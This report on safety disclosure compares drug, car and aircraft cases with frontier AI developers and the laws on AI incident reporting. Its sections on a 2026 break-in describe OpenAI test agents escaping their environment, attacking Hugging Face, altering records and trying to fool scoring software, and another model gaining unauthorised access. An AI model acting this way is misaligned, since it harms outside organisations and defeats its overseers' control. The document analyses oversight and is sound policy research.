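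Very large fines could prolong concealment. A manager who discovers in year three that the company should have reported a fault in year one may decide that admitting it has become too expensive. Others might protect themselves by reporting every trivial complaint, which would make the serious ones harder to find, or by avoiding research that could produce bad news, as the economic models of disclosure predict. These risks are reasons to set penalties carefully, but they do not justify a $35 million cap on the penalty for a $400 million gain.

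### Alternatives to a bigger fine

**Personal liability** reaches people who would not suffer from a fine on the company. In contrast to the eight cases in the table, Volkswagen's emissions fraud led to a seven-year prison sentence in the United States for a manager, Oliver Schmidt. Individual guilt is hard to prove in a large company, where one person may know about the test result, another about the design and a third about what the regulator has heard. Prosecutors may therefore be able to convict only someone junior, or nobody. Fear of prosecution can also discourage people from keeping records. In October 2009 Toyota cancelled a planned change to its accelerator pedals orally and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, to keep NHTSA from learning of the problem.

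One way to address this is to make senior executives vouch for the reporting. When the 2025 agreement ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has disclosed all the evidence of fraud the agreement required, and a knowingly false certificate would be a crime. This gives them a strong reason to ask what their engineers know, though a certificate would not prove that they knew it too.

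Penalties that grow daily give a company that is already late a reason to stop delaying. Under its 2014 settlement with NHTSA, GM paid $7,000 for each day after 3 April until it handed over a report on its internal investigation, a total of $441,000 for 63 days. But a daily penalty has little effect if the rate is too low. If a carmaker saves $400 million by delaying a recall for two years, it gains almost $550,000 a day, while a penalty of $7,000 a day would take nearly 14 years to reach $35 million. To be useful, a daily penalty would have to be tied to the number of products in use or to the money saved.

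**Leniency for self-reporting** has worked best against price-fixing cartels. Since 1993 American prosecutors have generally spared the first member of a cartel to confess. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose immediately after this change and then fell below its earlier level, which is consistent with more cartels being caught at first and fewer forming later. But a manufacturer hiding its own test results, unlike a cartel member, has no fellow conspirator who might confess first, although an employee can report it. In 2015 Congress let car industry whistleblowers collect 10 to 30 percent of large penalties, and in 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer.

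Whether leniency encourages companies to confess also depends on the size of the penalty it replaces. The carmaker in the earlier example expects to pay $7 million in penalties if it stays silent, so complete immunity would save it only $7 million, while confessing would require a $400 million recall. If the penalty were $2.5 billion, immunity would be worth $500 million, more than the recall would cost, and the company would do better to confess.

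Confidential reporting is instead meant for honest mistakes that people are afraid to admit. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA was a good choice to run it because it has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by filing within ten days, if the breach was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident, though the FAA can still record the violation.

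The system has received more than two million reports, which can reveal a confusing runway sign or a badly written procedure before anyone gets hurt. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how often such problems occur. The system also protects individuals who describe their own errors, whereas the evidence in the Takata and Boeing cases concerned a company's product and its sales.

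Under a separate FAA programme, companies can generally avoid a civil penalty if they disclose an inadvertent violation before the agency discovers it and then fix the problem. Southwest Airlines used this programme in March 2007, soon after finding that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying the aircraft for several days after the disclosure, and an FAA supervisor who knew about the missed inspections let the flights continue. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

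## What frontier AI developers know and what outsiders have been shown

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, control more of the evidence about their products than most manufacturers do. A car's crash recorder stays in the car, so the owner's lawyer can have it read. Most people use a model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude over the internet, and the developer keeps the record of what the model did. The main exceptions are models that anyone can download and run.

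### Records that only the developer holds

Some of these records concern AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.

| Record | What it can show | What outsiders can see without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs (what users and agents asked a model to do and what it did) | How often people seek dangerous help, and how the model responds | Their own conversations, and any that other users share |
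| Account bans | Who misused a model, and how long the developer took to notice | Very little, unless a banned user complains |
| Internal monitoring alerts | Whether the developer's software spotted a model misbehaving, and whether staff acted | Nothing |
| Incidents in training and testing | What models did before release, when some safeguards may be off | Only incidents that reach somebody else's computers |
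| Facts about unreleased models | What the company's newest models can do | Rumours and leaks |

A developer can use its usage logs to produce statistics that nobody else could. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

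Outsiders could not check this estimate, which depends on how OpenAI defines such a conversation and how well its software detects one. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would add about 800,000 people to the total. OpenAI warned that the conversations were rare and hard to measure. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less likely to die, because the logs don't record what people did afterwards. Kaiser could link its members' prescriptions to their deaths, but a health plan doesn't know which members confide in a chatbot.

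Courts can force a developer to hand over logs. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that producing them would invade users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Earlier in the case, the court had made OpenAI keep conversations that it would normally have deleted. The publishers can use the logs only for their lawsuit, so the order doesn't give safety regulators access to them, but it shows that a developer can produce logs in bulk.

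Privacy is still a serious objection to wider access. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users. They allege that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy. A regulator that read the same conversations could face similar complaints.

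Records of training and testing raise fewer privacy problems, since they mostly concern the developer's own agents, but outsiders see them only by invitation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor the agents they run internally. It has also carried out pilot risk assessments with both companies and with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

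### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents.

OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing, but Hugging Face, the victim of their attack, noticed it first. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts the company's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Gizmodo put the delay at about a week. If OpenAI's claim is true, it was not hiding the attack during that week,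 because it did not know what its own records contained. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's internal monitoring records might show whether its systems raised alerts that nobody read or raised none at all.

On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

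OpenAI also volunteered information. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, it disclosed that agents in training had been communicating without permission since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July. On 26 August it published a report acknowledging that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises that report and Hugging Face's statement. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but somebody who read only OpenAI's could easily conclude that neither company's customer data had been affected.

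California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had admitted to state investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

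If both figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about at most a third of the incidents. It may have published the serious cases and left out the trivial ones, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that breaks into another company could both count as a loss of control. It may also have found some incidents only recently, while searching its old records. Outsiders would need a date and a description for each incident to check these explanations, and the state says that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information on all of them. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms.

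No court has tested these allegations. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that the company took such behaviour seriously and had "engaged" constructively with the attorney general's office to share information. The quoted statement does not address the gap between 80 and 27.

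Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is partly fair. The figure of 80 comes from an investigation of one company, so it cannot show that OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than its rivals do. A developer with worse monitoring might honestly report fewer incidents, just as a device maker that never checked its service records would have appeared to report problems more promptly than Becton Dickinson. But the complaint doesn't explain why the public count was so much lower than the one OpenAI gave investigators.

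The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Whether any AI law required OpenAI to report the incidents is a separate question. The state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, order the return of improperly obtained money, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, would owe a combined $400,000 in penalties. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each customer misled by a safety claim.

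### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, study the attack at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out their findings and the terms of their access.

OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The answer could help the company, but the question is also a sensible one to ask after an accident.

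The agreement also excluded from the investigation the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, and its planned fixes. It excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which California's figure of 80 incidents later raised.

OpenAI kept custody of the evidence throughout. The investigators could not search its systems and had to ask for data, which OpenAI supplied several times. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

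The original plan was for one two-day visit, but the investigators found gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI said it had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The panel that investigated Guidant also depended on the company for documents, but made no such check.

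Agents had altered some of the records, and the investigators could not rule out alterations they had missed. Many transcripts also ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits on the investigation. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It had also been one of the models in the attack, and they could not be sure it was honest about what it read.

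OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside investigators' account, but it had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. One redaction covered how the company had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, and they praised the company for bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way.

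The investigators controlled the analysis, but OpenAI collected and held the data and had a say in publication. The findings are good evidence about what the agents did between those dates, but no evidence either way about how well OpenAI had supervised the agents.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

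The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policies and the messages, and to know what OpenAI had authorised METR to receive. OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

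A developer has good reason to control who learns its secrets, and it would probably give evaluators less access if it could not. But employees who think one badly judged message could get them fired will tell an evaluator only what their managers have approved. That could happen even if OpenAI's account of these three dismissals is accurate.

### METR at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. That is about 140 days of work, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR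 used mostly to analyse the data.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find a model's problems before the next one arrives. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

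Readers cannot check that estimate themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

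Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than the FDA's reason for keeping Guidant's failure counts secret, because a description of what speeds up AI research could help a competitor. If rapid progress is a danger, publishing that description could make matters worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them were needed for safety. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other analysts with the same access might have reached a different number.

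Evaluators do not always face such heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study addressed a more commercially sensitive question, which may explain its heavier redaction.

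METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic let it read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

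*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

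The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, and METR's figure is too uncertain to prove it wrong. The company had also given METR the more doubtful version, which suggests it was not trying to hide its doubts from everyone. But the public did not learn how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was, and that was the most useful thing to know. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

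### Withheld, redacted or never requested

Outsiders lack these pieces of evidence for different reasons, and not all of them count against the company. California says that it demanded details of OpenAI's incidents and that OpenAI refused to provide them in full. If so, OpenAI clearly withheld evidence, although it might still have a legal ground for refusing.

Anthropic's redactions leave the public with less information than it would like, but one outsider has read the evidence and everyone else knows it exists. Readers therefore know that the company investigated, whereas a company's silence is usually hard to interpret because they cannot tell whether it did.

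Outsiders sometimes lack information because they have not asked for it. The investigators at OpenAI reached no finding on its safeguards because they had agreed not to examine them, so the lack of a finding does not show that OpenAI refused a request. Similarly, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave that evidence out, but METR did not review that decision.

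### What Anthropic volunteered

In its August report, Anthropic also admitted to a gap in the software filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The company also disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

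Outsiders would have struggled to discover the gap in the filters. A contractor who never asked about weapons would have had no reason to notice that a filter was missing. The figure of 133 million conversations measures how much activity the filters missed. It does not measure how much of that activity was dangerous, a question no outsider could have asked without the report.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind, and he credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Embarrassing admissions make that assumption easier to accept, because a company that wanted only to look good would have left them out. But a company with something worse to hide could also admit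 to the filters, and readers of the public report could not tell the difference.

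## What AI laws require developers to report

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents to the government, and the European Union has its own rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only the Californian and European rules were in force, and California's arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### Four sets of rules

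California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define the term the same way.

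New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has summarised the code's reporting rules. Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the Act set out the AI Office's powers and the maximum fine.

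| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | Developer has facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Serious incident |
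| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Required content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Timeline, harm, chain of events, model's role, root cause, corrective action |
| Power to inspect records | None in the act | None, but officials can write rules requiring more information | Independent auditor sees records; state sees a redacted report | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model |
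| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A long internal inquiry therefore doesn't postpone the report, although it can when a carmaker investigates a defect.

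Illinois's auditors will be able to read everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the company can make them work on its premises without taking notes. The audit covers the law's section on safety plans and public reports, but not its section on incidents. An auditor would check whether a company follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported every incident it should have. State attorneys general also have general investigative powers, which California used to subpoena OpenAI.

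The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't. For the large developers, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, 100 times the maximum in New York or Illinois for a single repeat violation.

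### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Three of the four categories in the states' definition require harm. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control over a model only if somebody is injured or killed. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

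The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and applies only when all three of its elements are present. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the break-in against these elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and tried to complete their test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the examiner. But they may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and public reports in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. Outside investigators later found altered records, which make deception more plausible but don't prove that the agents were trying to mislead OpenAI.

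The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a hacking test with safety filters turned off. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets this requirement, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in an isolated environment and did not expect an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that the test was meant to elicit hacking.

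The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Stealing the answers to a test is far less harmful than killing 50 people. Skilful hacking may not be enough on its own, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more dangerous.

There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The fourth category requires evidence of increased risk, not actual harm, and an unplanned attack by about 700 agents on an uninvolved company could be that evidence. But California would have to argue that a similar attack could foreseeably cause deaths or damage on the scale the law describes.

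Requiring all three elements makes the test much harder to meet. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers thought the break-in was 60 percent likely to meet the first, 80 percent the second and 30 percent the third. If those chances are independent, the chance that it meets all three is about 14 percent.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report, because a date and a short description would satisfy most of the requirements. OpenAI had already published a summary voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list details that were still missing at the time, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The public would have learned even less from a mandatory report, since California exempts these reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027.

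Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a safety failure, even if no one is hurt. They would keep most of these reports brief and give officials the power to investigate further.

### The industry's case for narrow triggers

The Frontier Model Forum represents Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months before the break-in, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argued that reporting duties should depend on concrete thresholds or types of harm. It warned that a broad duty would bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things.

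These concerns are sensible, since too many trivial reports could be as unhelpful as the bulk tallies that carmakers send NHTSA. But the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and less severe incidents, and its sharing scheme began with only its member companies. If reporting were required only for physical injury or very large losses, reporting the Hugging Face break-in would be voluntary, and a regulator might never hear of a similar attack that the victim didn't notice.

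The brief also recommends deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, because a company may not know the cause of an incident within days. A two-stage report would solve this problem. The EU code already uses staged reporting, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

### The circular problem with internal models

Regulators find it harder to learn about models that a company uses only internally, since there are no customers to complain about them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how this problem can become circular. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company and then demands information from it. With an internal model, the company holds the facts that would establish coverage, such as how much computing power it used and what the model does, and the regulator cannot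 demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

A little-known company with few sales could train a model using twice the threshold amount of computing power and use it only for its own research. California's incident-reporting duty would apply to the company, but the state has no register of frontier developers and would have no reason to suspect that the company is one. The state would probably find out only from a leak or an accident.

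New York and Illinois will require only developers with revenue above $500 million to register, so this company would not be on their lists. Registration also does not show which models a company runs internally.

The problem is smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic, because every regulator knows that they are frontier developers, but regulators lack information about their unreleased models. All three state laws require large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper object that officials receive only summaries and have no independent way to check them. A developer could also have less to report if it assessed its models less often or less rigorously. State law limits this by requiring developers to follow their published safety plans, but they write those plans themselves.

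Incident reporting is similarly circular. Under the state laws, a developer's duty to report depends on whether a model deceived the developer or revealed a catastrophic risk, which may take a full investigation to establish.

### How the EU rules differ

The EU rules appear to cover more internal use. Kwon and Casper read the Act as usually covering a general-purpose model once a company builds it into a system for its own use in the EU, unless the system is solely for scientific research. Companies that sign the code must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving unreleased models.

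The Hugging Face break-in fits that description more easily than the states' definition. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report in the EU, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the law may not have required it. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which notes that the Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be to require a report.

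The AI Office can also ask for more than a company chooses to send. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had sent both companies requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

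The circular problem remains in Europe, though. Companies must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures, so it may not know what to ask about until something goes wrong. The office could ask about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced it.

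### Keeping logs and protecting employees

Even if a regulator knows what to ask for, the company may have deleted it. None of the three state laws requires developers to keep usage logs or internal monitoring alerts. They do require companies to keep, for five years, any information they redact from a published safety document. Illinois also requires companies to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Under the EU code, companies must keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years.

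The AI Act's logging duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 19 requires their providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for systems like applicant-screening software.

A developer could therefore delete its agents' logs after 30 days and learn two months later that the agents had attacked another company, without breaking any of the states' retention rules. Drug companies, by contrast, must keep raw data on adverse reactions for ten years. Keeping every chatbot conversation that long would create a serious privacy risk, but the risk is much smaller for the logs of a developer's own test agents.

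If the logs are gone, employees may be the only remaining source. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Under California's law, but not Illinois's, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

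These protections depend on whom the employee tells. California's new law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues within the company, but not to outside evaluators. It would probably not cover communications with METR, which Tomek Korbak says were the issue in his dismissal from OpenAI. Other California employment laws might still apply.

### Federal proposals and promises

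The United States has no federal law requiring frontier developers to report AI incidents. In September 2026, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* found that the White House's new plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for publicly reporting incidents that those models cause before release. The plan was confidential, and officials did not let companies photograph it when they presented it in August.

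The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would fill part of this gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model's deception of its developer, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, including one used only internally, to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

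However, the bill would not give the officials who receive incident reports the power to subpoena the underlying records, and it has no whistleblower protections. It would also override the three states' rules on incident reporting, transparency and audits.

Federal oversight currently relies partly on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

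## Whether the record of other industries applies to frontier AI

People who want regulators to see more of AI developers' records often point to what drug, car and aircraft makers have done with theirs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI developers alone hold the decisive evidence about how their models behave.
2. Companies in that position have sometimes withheld the evidence.
3. AI developers have similar incentives.
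4. Outside sources cannot fill the gap.

Regulators therefore need evidence they can obtain or check without the developer's consent. Bommasani and colleagues made a version of this argument in their 2025 report for California, which recommends "trust but verify". They accept that developers know the most about their models' risks, and want independent experts to check developers' claims. They do not endorse any particular law.

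### What outsiders can see for themselves

Anyone can query a released model, or download an open-weight model and study it on their own computers. Victims of an attack also have records. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from developers.

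But victims see only what reaches their own computers. Hugging Face could not tell from its logs why the agents had broken in. Early reports said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board inside OpenAI's systems.

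Evidence from inside the company can also clear a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating models that misbehave, argues that a harmful action alone does not prove that a model has harmful aims. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

The first premise is therefore strong for models that a company is still training or uses only internally. It is weaker for released models, although outsiders still cannot see how most people use them.

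### What exposed cases can prove

The Merck, Guidant, Takata and Boeing cases are well documented because somebody exposed them. They show that companies can withhold safety evidence for years, but not how often companies do so.

Suppose 1,000 companies each discover a serious fault in a product. If 1 percent of them hide it and half of those are caught, the public hears of five scandals. If 10 percent hide it and only one in twenty of those is caught, the public still hears of five scandals, although concealment is ten times as common. In both cases, companies that promptly reported the fault would attract little attention.

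Bommasani and colleagues add two more industries, tobacco and energy. Tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. From the 1960s through the 1980s, energy companies' climate models accurately predicted global warming, but those companies also stressed uncertainty in public. The researchers chose these cases because earlier regulation might have changed the outcome, so the companies are not a random sample either.

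The studies of late reports to the FDA cover whole industries and avoid this problem, but they measure lateness, which often has innocent causes. An average across 3,000 device makers would also be a poor guide to how the few companies that train frontier models behave.

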